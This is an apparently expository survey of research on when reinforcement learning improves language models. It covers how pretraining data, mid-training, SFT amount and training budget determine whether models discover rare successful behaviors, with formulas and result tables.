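In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) wrote a text game in which they could set how often a model already did the right thing. The player must clear an obstacle, such as a locked chest, using a key or a hammer. In most games the key opens the chest four times in five and the hammer does nothing. In a few games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. Every failed try produces the message "nothing", which could mean bad luck or a changed lock.

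Suppose 5% of chests have a changed lock. After $k$ failures with the key, the probability that this chest is one of them is

$$\pi(k) = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^k}$$

The probability $\pi$ that the hammer will work is 21% after one failure with the key, 57% after two and 87% after three. If the player has one try left, the key wins with probability $0.8(1-\pi)$ and the hammer with probability $\pi$, so the hammer is better once $\pi$ passes 0.44. The best player tries the key twice and then uses the hammer.

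Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues pretrained models with 10.7 million parameters on nine million generated games in which a script switched tools with probability $\pi(k)$. The models closely matched the script's switching probabilities, choosing the hammer 56% of the time after two failures. GRPO then made their choices more decisive. The hammer's share rose to 77% after two failures and fell from 22% to 10% after one failure, when the key is still the better bet.

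The next experiment made the timely switch rare. In most of the new training games, a different script kept trying the key until it had failed four times, which was too late to matter. Across seven versions of the corpus, switches made up between one in 23 and one in 23,000 of the decisions after two failures. Each version had ten base models, and each base model went through reinforcement learning three times, with groups of 4, 16 or 64 attempts. This made 210 runs of 102,400 attempts each.

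When the switch to the hammer was most frequent at the start, 21 of 30 runs learned to make it. None of the 90 runs where it started at one in 232 or rarer did. In those runs, training cut the hammer's small initial probability by between a quarter and a half, because using the key won most games and so kept being reinforced.

The tests covered nine rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool. The model learned to switch tools on none of the rules in 138 runs, on all nine in 53, and on some in only 19. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules, yet its probability of switching tools on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suspect that the model learns a general habit of trying the other tool when the usual one fails, so a success on any obstacle strengthens the habit on all of them, but they have not looked inside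 the networks to check. In the one-logit model of the last section, by contrast, a task that never produces a success never improves.

Which runs "took off", meaning that the model learned more than half the rules, looked like chance. But one number, available before training, predicted the odds. A group of attempts can teach the switch only if at least one attempt switches in time and wins. Let $q_i$ be the base model's chance of doing this in one attempt at problem $i$. If each problem appears once, in a group of $N$ attempts, the expected number of successful groups over the whole run is

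$$D = \sum_i \left[1 - (1-q_i)^N\right]$$

A curve fitted to 400 runs then gives the chance of take-off:

$$P = 1 - \exp\left(-e^{\,-5.75 + 3.47\log_{10} D}\right)$$

About 10 expected successful groups give one chance in ten, about 35 give even odds, and about 80 give nine chances in ten.

If a behavior succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, about 1.6% of groups of 16 contain a success. Getting the 35 successful groups needed for even odds of learning it would therefore take about 2,200 groups, or 35,000 attempts. A 90% chance would take about 5,000 groups. If the behavior could succeed on only one problem in twenty, like the hammer, even odds would take about 44,000 groups. R1-Zero's run used 32 groups a step, so it went through 2,200 groups in about 70 steps. But the figure of 35 comes from one puzzle and one training recipe, and nobody has shown that it holds for a model like R1-Zero.

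The formula also explains why runs with larger groups took off less often on the same total number of attempts, since a second success in a group adds little. The table below assumes, for illustration, that an attempt at a changed lock has a 1% chance of a winning switch. It compares the expected count with the results of the runs with the most frequent switch.

| Attempts per group | Groups in the run | Groups with a changed lock (about 5%) | Expected successful groups, at 1% per attempt | Runs that took off, of 10 |
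|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25,600 | 1,280 | 50 | 9 |
| 16 | 6,400 | 320 | 48 | 9 |
| 64 | 1,600 | 80 | 38 | 3 |
| 256 | 400 | 20 | 18 | 1 |

With groups of 256, the run includes only about 20 changed locks, so it cannot reach 35 successful groups however often the model tries the hammer. When the model saw the same 400 problems eight times each, the number of runs that took off rose from 1 of 10 to all 10. Repetition helped even when the number of groups stayed the same. With groups of 4 and a rarer switch, 6 of 10 runs took off when the model saw each problem once, and all 10 did when it saw each one 32 times. The count predicted about 6 in both cases because it uses the base model's success rate and ignores improvement during the run.

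The same count suggested that the 90 failed runs had been too short. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues returned to the switch that appeared once in 232 decisions, this time with four to eight times the budget, and 15 of 20 runs took off, against a prediction of 15.1. For a switch ten times rarer, they estimate that a run would need about 40 times the original budget to have an even chance of taking off. One long run per base model succeeded for 9 of 10 base models, but when the same budget was split into eight short runs, only 3 of 10 had at least one run that took off.

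The number of successful groups a run needs before it takes off depends on the training recipe. In tests of twelve recipe changes, a lower learning rate or a simpler optimizer raised this number two to three times. A strong penalty for moving away from the base model raised it by about half. So did dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation, which standard GRPO does but the main experiments did not. The theory in the last section suggests that this division should lower the number, but the division also gives more weight to rare failures with the key, which may partly explain the discrepancy. Model size, from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters, made no detectable difference. In every setting, the number of successful groups predicted take-off better than the number of attempts or distinct problems.

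### How much pretraining is enough

In the puzzle, a switch could be rare only because the training games rarely showed it. A model partway through ordinary pretraining, by contrast, does most things badly. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) studied how early such a model can learn from its own attempts. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved copies along the way. They then applied GRPO to each copy without SFT first, using groups of 32 attempts.

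After pretraining on 4 billion tokens, the model solved about 2% of the problems in GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems. Reinforcement learning raised this to about 18%. A common rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter, or 20 billion for a model of this size, so the improvement came well before pretraining would normally stop. From 10 billion pretraining tokens onward, reinforcement learning alone did better on a single attempt than SFT on one worked solution per problem, and about as well as SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

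The 18% comes from a favorable run. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, whether a run improved depended only on the random seed, the number that fixes its chance events. This instability disappeared by 10 billion tokens. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), the blog version of the study, explains that the team ran four seeds on the early copies and reported the best. In two runs from the 4-billion-token copy, the reward on the training problems rose along nearly identical curves, so it did not reveal that one run was failing on held-out problems. That run got stuck at a held-out score of about 10%, which is what a correctly formatted wrong answer earns.

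Here too, luck decided the outcome when the starting ability was low. In the puzzle, the model failed because it found too few successes to learn from. Here it earned plenty of reward on the training problems, but what it learned did not carry over to new ones.

Bansal and colleagues also tried groups of 5 and 64 attempts. For the harder set, they chose questions that the model answered correctly at most 8 times in 64. Both group sizes reached similar scores, but groups of 5 needed much less computation, especially on the harder questions. As in the puzzle, many small groups worked better than a few large ones when computation was limited, though here the large groups eventually caught up.

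*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used chess to measure the effect of pretraining more finely. The team pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess. They then gave the models a cold start, using SFT to teach them to write out several possible continuations before choosing one. Next, they trained the models with GRPO on puzzles with a single designated solution, where a model earned 1 if it found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. For four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, the team started reinforcement learning from several stages of pretraining, 36 combinations in all.

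A model's pretraining loss, measured on human games it had not seen, was an excellent guide to how well it would solve puzzles after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between lower loss and higher pass@1 was 0.93 after a little reinforcement learning and 0.99 after a lot. Further training on puzzles therefore did not let weakly pretrained models catch up. More pretraining data even made the later improvement faster. Shen and colleagues combine the two effects in one formula:

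$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C}{C_{\text{ref}}}$$

Here $R$ is pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, $L$ is the pretraining loss, $N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens and $C$ is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. $f$ is the performance at a reference amount of compute, $C_{\text{ref}}$, and rises as the loss falls. $g$ is the number of percentage points gained from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, and it depends about twice as strongly on the logarithm of $T$ as on the logarithm of $N$. In fits that left out one model size at a time, ten times as many pretraining tokens raised $g$ by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points.

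To test the formula, the team predicted each run from the other 35. The typical error was about one percentage point when they supplied the run's actual pretraining loss, and about two when they predicted the loss too. Leaving out all the runs of the largest model raised the error to nearly five points, which suggests how risky it is to extrapolate to bigger models. The formula describes only the part of training before the curve flattens, because it is a straight line in $\log C$ and would otherwise rise forever.

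When total compute is fixed, more pretraining leaves less for reinforcement learning. At small budgets, more pretraining worked better because extra reinforcement learning could not make up for a weaker starting model. The best share for reinforcement learning grew with the budget, from 5% to 32% of total compute for the 20-million-parameter model. Across model sizes, the fitted formula gives a best share of about 20% at budgets where a 50-million-parameter model is the best size, and 28% at budgets where a 680-million-parameter model is. Small departures from the best split barely change predicted performance.

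The results above are for success on a single attempt. For the larger models, pass@16, the share of puzzles solved within 16 attempts, stayed almost flat during reinforcement learning and sometimes fell slightly. Using the compute for pretraining instead would often have raised pass@16 more.

The chess result is consistent with the warning from Chen, Huang and colleagues, mentioned in the last section, that loss can be a poor guide to how well a model covers good answers. All the chess models read the same kind of games, so a lower loss meant a better grasp of the material that the puzzles use. Shen and colleagues found the same two patterns in a 1-billion-parameter language model, which they tested on mathematics at 14 points between 10 and 200 billion pretraining tokens. Every copy had again learned from the same mixture of text. When the mixture differs between models, loss is no longer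 a fair way to compare them, and the main question becomes what the text contains.

### What the pretraining text has to contain

Bansal and colleagues faced this question when they moved from grade-school problems to the competition problems in MATH. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the pretrained copies raised scores by 5 to 10 points, according to the blog version, but the scores never reached those from SFT.

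The first remedy was a larger model, with 4 billion parameters, pretrained on the same text. It scored higher both before and after reinforcement learning, but it gained no more from the training and still trailed the combination of SFT and reinforcement learning. The second remedy kept the model at 1 billion parameters and added 10 billion tokens of pretraining text, mostly mathematics. The gain from reinforcement learning was then much larger, and direct reinforcement learning matched SFT. But more than a billion of the added tokens were worked solutions to MATH-style problems, so the added pretraining partly served as SFT.

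Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, had finer control over content because they generated every problem themselves. Each is a word problem, for example about the animals in a zoo, and its difficulty is the number of arithmetic operations needed to solve it. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. A solution counted only if the answer and every step were correct. Within 128 attempts, the models could solve nearly all problems with 2 to 10 operations, some with 11 to 14, and almost none with 15 to 20.

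The team then trained copies of the same model on problems with different numbers of operations. Problems with 11 to 14 operations worked best. Training on them improved pass@128 in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were harder than anything in either stage of training. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. On problems with 7 to 10 operations, the reward soon stopped rising because the model had little left to learn. On problems with 17 to 20 operations, it hardly rose. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing tasks that the model fails on one attempt but solves within several, and updating the selection as the model improves.

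They describe the hardest problems as out of reach, but the puzzle experiments suggest that the budget may also have been too small. If the model solved a 17-operation problem once in 100,000 attempts, a run over about 205,000 problems, with six attempts at each, would contain only about 12 successful groups. In the puzzle, that number gave slightly better than one chance in ten. The threshold for arithmetic may be quite different, and nobody has tested the idea with a longer run.

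A similar experiment changed the setting of the problems instead of their length. The pretraining text included zoo problems of every difficulty, but only the simplest school problems, with two operations. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally, with up to 20 operations. When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining text, the model did not learn to solve long ones. When they made up 1%, it learned to solve even those with 20 operations. The skill of handling long problems came from the zoo problems, and the model apparently needed only enough school problems to connect the new vocabulary to that skill.

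The 1% figure is not a general minimum. In another experiment, school problems again made up 0.1% of the pretraining text but came in every length, and the model improved on them even when reinforcement learning used none. What the examples covered mattered at least as much as their number. When pretraining included only two-operation school problems, at 1% of the text, the model still needed to practice on some school problems during reinforcement learning. Raising their share to about 10% of the practice problems increased pass@128 on school problems by more than 76 points.

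Zhang and colleagues also varied how much of the pretraining text came from the harder end of the 2-to-10-operation range, while keeping reinforcement learning fixed at 11 to 14 operations. A larger share of hard problems always led to a better final model. But the improvement from reinforcement learning was largest when that share was modest, around 20%, and shrank when it was higher. A large gain from reinforcement learning can therefore be a sign that pretraining left something out, and the pipeline with the largest gain is not necessarily the best.

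Mid-training can also supply the missing material between the two stages. It continues next-token prediction on text chosen to resemble the later tasks, much as a cold start does with worked solutions. To compare mid-training fairly with reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues measured both in the same unit of compute. One practice problem with six attempts takes about as much compute as 20,000 tokens of mid-training, because reinforcement learning requires generating the attempts, comparing them with a reference model and updating the model on them.

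One study divided a fixed budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning, using mostly problems with 11 to 14 operations for both. Spending 80% on mid-training and 20% on reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems in that range. For problems with 15 to 20 operations, the best split for pass@1 was 20% mid-training and 80% reinforcement learning. Some mid-training nearly always helped, and combining the two methods beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems. Reinforcement learning alone did better only for pass@128 on those problems with a large budget.

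### Which attempts become more likely

A higher average score can hide losses on individual problems. Chess is well suited to finding them because each position has a limited number of legal moves. Before and after reinforcement learning, Shen and colleagues sampled 128 reasoning traces for each position and averaged the probability that the model assigned to each move across those traces.

On easy puzzles, the correct move was usually already among the model's top three, and training made it more likely. On hard puzzles, two opposite changes became more common. Sometimes a correct move that started below 5% probability rose into the top three. Other times the correct move stayed outside the top three, and the wrong move that the model already preferred became even more likely. Training thus found new solutions to some puzzles and reinforced mistakes on others, which helps explain why pass@16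 hardly changed.

The discoveries are consistent with hill climbing, since even a move with a probability of 1% appears in about 8% of groups of eight attempts. Shen and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning had simply exaggerated the old preferences by raising every probability to the same power. The policy became more sharply peaked on average, but this explanation fit the data only moderately well, and the fit varied widely between positions.

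In these runs, reinforcement learning also led the models to consider more and better alternatives in their written reasoning and to choose better among short plans. They did not look further ahead, however, and still struggled with continuations of more than five moves.

Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning's effect on rarer solutions depended on the training that came before it. Starting from the pretrained model, it raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. After SFT on the same questions, it still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. SFT had already raised pass@32 a good deal, however, so both routes finished with about the same pass@32. The researchers take this difference in effect as evidence that SFT, more than reinforcement learning, is responsible for the narrowing that others have reported, but this is still disputed.

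The number of worked solutions also mattered. The dataset held about 23 per problem, and SFT on all of them produced better pass@8 and pass@32 than any amount of reinforcement learning. This is consistent with the theory that a narrow set of examples leaves a model with fewer methods. However, SFT lowered scores on six tests unrelated to mathematics by an average of 4 to 8 points, while direct reinforcement learning left them essentially unchanged. Averaging an SFT update and a reinforcement learning update at every step avoided that loss. It also gave the best pass@32 of any recipe with one solution per problem, but a lower pass@1.

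### From small worlds to large models

The four experiments differ in ways that matter when comparing their results:

| Study | Text or game | Largest model trained with reinforcement learning | Distinct tokens | SFT before reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues | Obstacles and tools | 85 million parameters | 108 | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Arithmetic word problems | 100 million | 2,200 | No, but mid-training in some runs |
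| Shen and colleagues | Chess (main experiments) | 680 million | 81 | Yes |
| Bansal and colleagues | Web text and mathematics | 4 billion | Ordinary vocabulary | In some runs |

In all four studies, reinforcement learning worked when the model already succeeded occasionally, and its pretraining data largely determined how often it did. The studies differ on how to describe this starting ability. Shen and colleagues use pretraining loss, which works well within one kind of text. Bansal and colleagues find that the pretrained model's pass@k predicts its score after reinforcement learning, even across their different pretraining mixtures. The count of successful groups is closest to the mechanism because it reflects both the model's ability and the size of the training run. You can't tell from a pass rate alone whether a task is too hard, since the same rare switch was unlearnable with one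 training budget and learnable with a larger one.

The studies also differ on whether larger models gain more from reinforcement learning. In chess, larger models improved slightly faster. In the puzzle and on MATH, they gained no more than smaller ones, although the larger model scored higher on MATH. All of these experiments used models far smaller than R1-Zero's base model, so they cannot rule out that size matters more at that scale.

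Training small models from scratch lets researchers isolate causes. If two models differ only in whether 0.1% or 1% of their training text used a school setting, and only the second learns to solve long school problems, the difference in text is the cause. Nobody can make that comparison with a model whose developers don't know what it was trained on. Small models are also cheap enough to train hundreds of times, which is how researchers found the all-or-nothing pattern. Had they seen only one run near the threshold, which might be all a large developer could afford, they could have concluded that the switch was either easy or impossible to learn.

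The thresholds are much less likely to transfer. In the puzzle, one habit works for all nine rules, so a few dozen successes can teach the model to use it for all of them. Repairing software requires many habits, and successes at one repair may not help much with another. Realistic tasks can also be solved in many ways, so it is unclear what a developer should count. Even a simple pass rate takes several thousand attempts per task to estimate reasonably well when the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues avoided this sampling by calculating the probability of each switch directly from the model, which is possible when the game offers a short list of valid actions.

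They also tried the puzzle on a real language model, OLMo-3-7B, whose developers have released versions from several stages of training. On single decisions it behaved roughly as expected, and it was slower to give up a tool when its prior for that tool was stronger. But they could not run reinforcement learning on it. Even the final version won only 60% of ordinary games, and it lost nearly all the others by replying with an invalid action.

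## Experiments that change the starting behaviour of existing models

Outside researchers cannot pretrain Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama again on different text, but they can train a released copy to show a small new behaviour, then run the same reinforcement learning on the altered copy and the original. If the altered copy improves more, the added training caused the difference, even though the rest of the model's history is unknown.

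### Why Qwen learned Countdown and Llama did not

In the game Countdown, the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two pretrained models of similar size on Countdown, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both started with similarly low scores and went through 250 steps of PPO with four attempts per puzzle. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy rose. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

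The researchers had another model count four habits in the solutions: checking a result (verification), abandoning an approach that isn't working (backtracking), aiming for an intermediate number (subgoal setting), and working backward from the target (backward chaining). Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B showed more of them than the small Llama but still seldom backtracked.

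Gandhi and colleagues tested whether the habits mattered by giving Llama a cold start, which they call priming. They instructed Claude 3.5 Sonnet to use particular habits when writing solutions to Countdown puzzles, then trained Llama on 1,000 of these solutions with SFT. After priming with solutions that included backtracking, Llama's gains from reinforcement learning matched or exceeded Qwen's. When the solutions showed all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification, while the other two faded.

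Priming also made responses longer, so two control sets were used to test the effect of length alone. One left the reasoning empty, and the other filled it with placeholder tokens to match the length of the real solutions. Llama reached only 30–35% after priming with either set. Training on empty reasoning also harmed Qwen, which stopped using the habits it already had.

Priming Llama with wrong answers worked as well as priming it with right ones, provided the solutions showed the habits. This makes sense if the examples mainly taught Llama to search. A model that checks each combination against the target and tries another if it misses has several chances within one attempt, and training can then reinforce the searches that succeed. Other kinds of wrong text might not work, since a failed Countdown solution can still contain correct arithmetic and sensible changes of plan.

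Examples from a single game might teach a habit that works only there, so Gandhi and colleagues tried more general text. They selected mathematical web pages that showed the habits and had Qwen2.5-32B rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers. The same model rewrote a comparison set that showed little of the habits. Each set had 8.3 million tokens. Llama continued pretraining on one set or the other before reinforcement learning on Countdown. It did about as well as Qwen after training on the first set, but improved little after training on the second. Because one model rewrote both sets, exposure to Qwen's prose can't explain the difference. But all the reinforcement learning was on Countdown, and the useful habits may be different in programming or other games.

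### Adding text before reinforcement learning

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *OctoThinker*, found a similar gap on ordinary mathematics problems. With identical GRPO training, Qwen2.5-3B improved on every test, while Llama-3.2-3B barely improved and got worse on GSM8K. Llama would begin its response with the box meant for the final answer and then repeat itself up to the 4,096-token limit.

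The team mid-trained Llama on 20 billion tokens before repeating the reinforcement learning. The gains from reinforcement learning were large when the text came from MegaMath-Web-Pro, a collection of mathematical web pages refined by a language model. With FineMath-4plus, another mathematical collection, the gains were small and the repetition returned. The two versions of Llama had scored almost the same before reinforcement learning, so an ordinary test at that point would not have shown the difference.

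Adding long worked solutions that included checking and backtracking helped further but made training unstable, with sudden drops in score and very long responses. Short worked solutions helped only after the team added instruction-following text, about 1% of the mixture. With a larger version of the recipe, using 220 billion tokens, Llama matched Qwen2.5 models of the same size after reinforcement learning.

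In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to seven pretrained models from four families, with 3 to 24 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning alone left most of them with AIME scores near zero. When about 27 billion tokens of mid-training came first, the average score over six tests of mathematics, code and science rose from under 12 to between 29 and 42. When the mid-training text included science, reinforcement learning then added 17 to 28 points on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Varying the mix of problems used in reinforcement learning changed results by less than two points.

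These totals don't measure how much better the models learned from their own attempts. Mid-training alone raised mathematics scores by 15 to 40 points, and its text included worked solutions generated by stronger models. A model can therefore finish higher because it started higher. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) carefully distinguishes a higher start from better learning. Its mid-trained model began reinforcement learning about two points ahead on SWE-bench Verified and was still ahead after 20 steps, which shows only that the early part of training didn't erase the lead.

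In *MidTool* (2026), a study of tool use, the mid-trained models improved faster at first, but those without mid-training nearly caught up on training reward. The mid-trained models still did clearly better on three tests outside the training environment. Models with similar reward curves can differ in how well their learning transfers, as in two of Bansal and colleagues' runs.

*ReMiT* (2026) reports that gains from mid-training usually survived later stages, but that the strongest base model did not always become the strongest final model.

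### When a better score after SFT is misleading

Developers commonly pick the model with the highest score after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and run reinforcement learning on it. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested this practice in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* by training hundreds of models. In one set, based on Llama3-8B-Instruct, the score after SFT explained 43% of the variation in the score after reinforcement learning. Models with higher scores after SFT did better after reinforcement learning on average, but the model with the highest SFT score was often not the one that ended up best.

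Repetition was one cause. Before reinforcement learning, eight passes over the same examples gave a higher score than two passes, but after it they gave a visibly lower score. Two passes over half the examples usually beat one pass over all of them, before and after reinforcement learning, so some repetition helps.

A model trained on short worked solutions learned them quickly because they were close to what it already wrote, but it then gained much less from reinforcement learning than a model trained on solutions of mixed length. Very weak models may be an exception. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites several studies in which such models struggled to learn from long solutions and did better with short ones.

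Kang and colleagues found that pass@64 after SFT and loss on held-out worked solutions were better predictors. The loss rises when the model starts to memorize its training examples. The table shows how well each measure ranked the models by their eventual pass@1. A score of 1 would be a perfect ranking.

| Model | What varied in SFT | pass@1 | pass@64 | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Number of examples and passes | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
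| Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | Number of examples and passes | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Which examples | 0.69 | 0.94 | not comparable |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | Which examples | 0.70 | 0.98 | not comparable |

Qwen3-4B-Base behaved differently. Training it on more SFT examples considerably raised its score before reinforcement learning but did not change its score afterwards. More passes over the same examples lowered the score after reinforcement learning.

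Too much SFT may do harm by making a model's attempts too similar. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems for 1 to 5.8 passes, then ran 400 steps of GRPO on each version. Between the shortest and longest SFT, pass@1 rose from 15.1% to 18.7% and entropy fell by nearly half. The best pass@10 during GRPO was 80.6% for the version with one pass of SFT and 48.1% for the one with 5.8.

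Aphale and Liu attribute the failure to a lack of signal. With groups of eight, more than half the groups give no signal once the pass rate drops below 8.3%. In one run, the pass rate of the most heavily fine-tuned version had fallen to 2% by step 200, when about 85% of groups would have given no signal. That explains why the pass rate didn't recover, but not why it fell, because at the starting pass rate only about a fifth of groups would have given no signal.

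The size of the effect is also uncertain. Those pass@10 figures come from 20 attempts at each of 40 problems. With 128 attempts per problem, pass@10 after GRPO was 59.7% for one pass through the SFT data and 55.3% for 5.8 passes, and GRPO had lowered pass@10 at every amount of SFT. The best result, 64.3%, came from about two passes. A larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, started with a pass rate of at least 35%, and extra SFT did not harm it.

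Two other papers report similar results. *SignalReasoner* (2026), which trains a 3-billion-parameter model for signal-processing problems, reports noticeably worse results when reinforcement learning starts from the last SFT checkpoint instead of an earlier one. *PriFT* (2026) compares several fine-tuning methods and reports that one of them scored higher than ordinary SFT after fine-tuning but gained less from reinforcement learning, especially on pass@16.

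*Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) introduces a form of SFT that keeps the model's choices more varied. When followed by GRPO, this method averaged 58.7% on mathematics tests, compared with 53.7% for ordinary SFT followed by GRPO. But the variety has to be among plausible solutions. When Aphale and Liu raised entropy by training the model to spread a little probability over every token in its vocabulary, the best pass@10 during GRPO fell to 21.4%.

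### Finding a first success

All these methods adjust a model that already succeeds occasionally. For tasks with a pass rate near zero, one option is SFT on worked solutions. Researchers have also tried giving the model temporary help during reinforcement learning.

**Examples in the prompt.** Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, place two solved examples before some of the training problems. At step $t$ of a run of $T$ steps, a problem gets examples with probability

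$$p_t = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{t-1}{T-1}\right)$$

At the start, half the problems come with examples, and by the end none do. The model writes its own attempt either way, and GRPO updates it as usual. At least half the problems come without examples throughout, so the model cannot learn to depend on them. On one task, the final score was 31% when half the problems had examples at the start, 26% when none did, and 23% when all did.

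The puzzle examples came from collections of 20 problems for each of five tasks, with reasoning written by GPT-5.2. The coding examples came from a collection of 50 programs in Q, a terse language for financial databases that rarely appears in public code. The control was the same reinforcement learning without examples. Agashe and colleagues also repeated the puzzle experiments with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group. The table gives success rates in percent, measured without examples except in the third column. The puzzle results are for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and the Q results are for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with extra pretraining on Q.

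| Task | Before training | Before training, examples in prompt | GRPO | GRPO with temporary examples | RLOO | RLOO with temporary examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 1.3 | 8.7 | 53.3 | 75.7 | 20.3 | 67.3 |
| Making 24 from four numbers | 4.3 | 6.7 | 48.0 | 60.7 | 23.0 | 66.0 |
| Spelling backward | 4.3 | 4.0 | 51.0 | 52.7 | 63.7 | 89.7 |
| Number patterns (ARC-1D) | 4.7 | 2.0 | 26.0 | 30.7 | 10.3 | 8.0 |
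| Matrix operations | 1.3 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 1.7 |
| Programming in Q | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 26.3 | – | – |

The word sorting results fit the intended explanation. If every problem had the average pass rate, the share of groups of eight that give a signal would rise from 10% to 52% with the examples. On the number patterns, GRPO did better with the examples even though they lowered the initial success rate, so they must sometimes help in another way. Under RLOO, the examples made performance worse on two tasks.

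In the Q experiment, the grader gave partial credit for each test a program passed. The model trained with plain GRPO wrote valid Q 89% of the time but seldom solved the whole problem. With temporary solved examples, the model wrote valid Q 81% of the time but solved five times as many problems. Plain GRPO didn't use these examples, so the comparison can't show whether brief SFT on them would have worked as well.

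**Partial solutions.** A trainer can also supply the beginning of a correct solution and let the model finish it. In the 20-decision software repair from the theory section, a model that gets each decision right 70% of the time almost never succeeds alone. If the trainer supplies the first 15 decisions, the pass rate is $0.7^5$, or 17%, and 95% of groups give a signal. Suppose training then raises the model's reliability on the last five decisions to 90%. If the trainer now supplies only the first ten, the pass rate is $0.7^5 \times 0.9^5$, or 10%, and about 80% of groups still give a signal. Repeating this moves the starting point back until the model does the whole task.

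The method needs a correct solution to start from. Agashe and colleagues describe hints of this kind as a way to rescue failed attempts, but they warn that relying too heavily on solutions the model didn't produce can steer it toward paths that don't generalize.

*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests lighter help in the middle of a solution. The model writes 15 of the 16 attempts in each group alone. In the remaining attempt, a copy of the model that has already been trained with reinforcement learning replaces tokens to which it assigns a much lower probability than the current policy does. The trainer uses that attempt only if the answer is correct, and it stops the help after 60 steps. Two Qwen models improved more on mathematics and science tests with this method than with DAPO, the GRPO variant used as the control. But the helper came from a complete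 DAPO run, so the method speeds up learning on problems where ordinary training already works, and the experiment does not test tasks with almost no initial success.

**Curricula.** A curriculum usually starts with easier tasks and removes them as the model improves. Some environments adjust the difficulty automatically. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined a curriculum with a small amount of teaching. Each of three rounds had three stages:

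1. The model made up to 256 attempts at every training problem, and the researchers sorted the problems into five bands by how many attempts it needed for a first success. The hardest band held those it never solved.
2. A teacher model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 problems in the two hardest bands, and the model went through SFT on them.
3. GRPO trained the model on a chosen range of bands.

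The new method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, across five models and three mathematics tests. The control, reinforcement learning without the curriculum or the teacher, lowered it by 0.5 points. The two differed most for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, where the new method raised pass@256 from 73.6% to 88.0% and the control lowered it to 55.4%. For Qwen3-8B, the control did better on two of the three tests.

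No run separates the teacher's solutions from the choice of problems, so either could be responsible. Training often didn't progress from easy bands to hard ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, trained first on the hardest band alone, then on the two hardest, and finally on all five. Some starting scores look too low. A model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions from R1 solved only 15% of MATH500 with one attempt per problem, perhaps because a length limit cut off its answers. If so, some of the gain could come from learning to finish sooner.

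For the three Qwen models, the hardest band held only 61 to 113 of the 1,948 training problems. By the end of training, the models could solve between a third and two-thirds of these, but could no longer solve a few others within 256 attempts. Cai and colleagues calculate that the pass rate on even these hardest problems could have been as high as 1.2%, which would give a signal in about one in six groups of 16 attempts. These results, like Zhang, Neubig and Yue's experiments with arithmetic, are stronger evidence about problems at the edge of a model's ability than about those far beyond it.

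### The unknown history of the starting model

An intervention can show that something is enough to help a particular model, but not why the model lacked it. Wang and colleagues suspect that differences in pretraining explain the gap between Qwen and Llama, but nobody can check this because the developers have not disclosed enough about their pretraining text. Training Llama on mathematical web pages closed the gap on ordinary problems, and training it on 1,000 solved puzzles closed the gap on Countdown. Either kind of training may have supplied what Llama missed in pretraining, or produced the same result in a different way.

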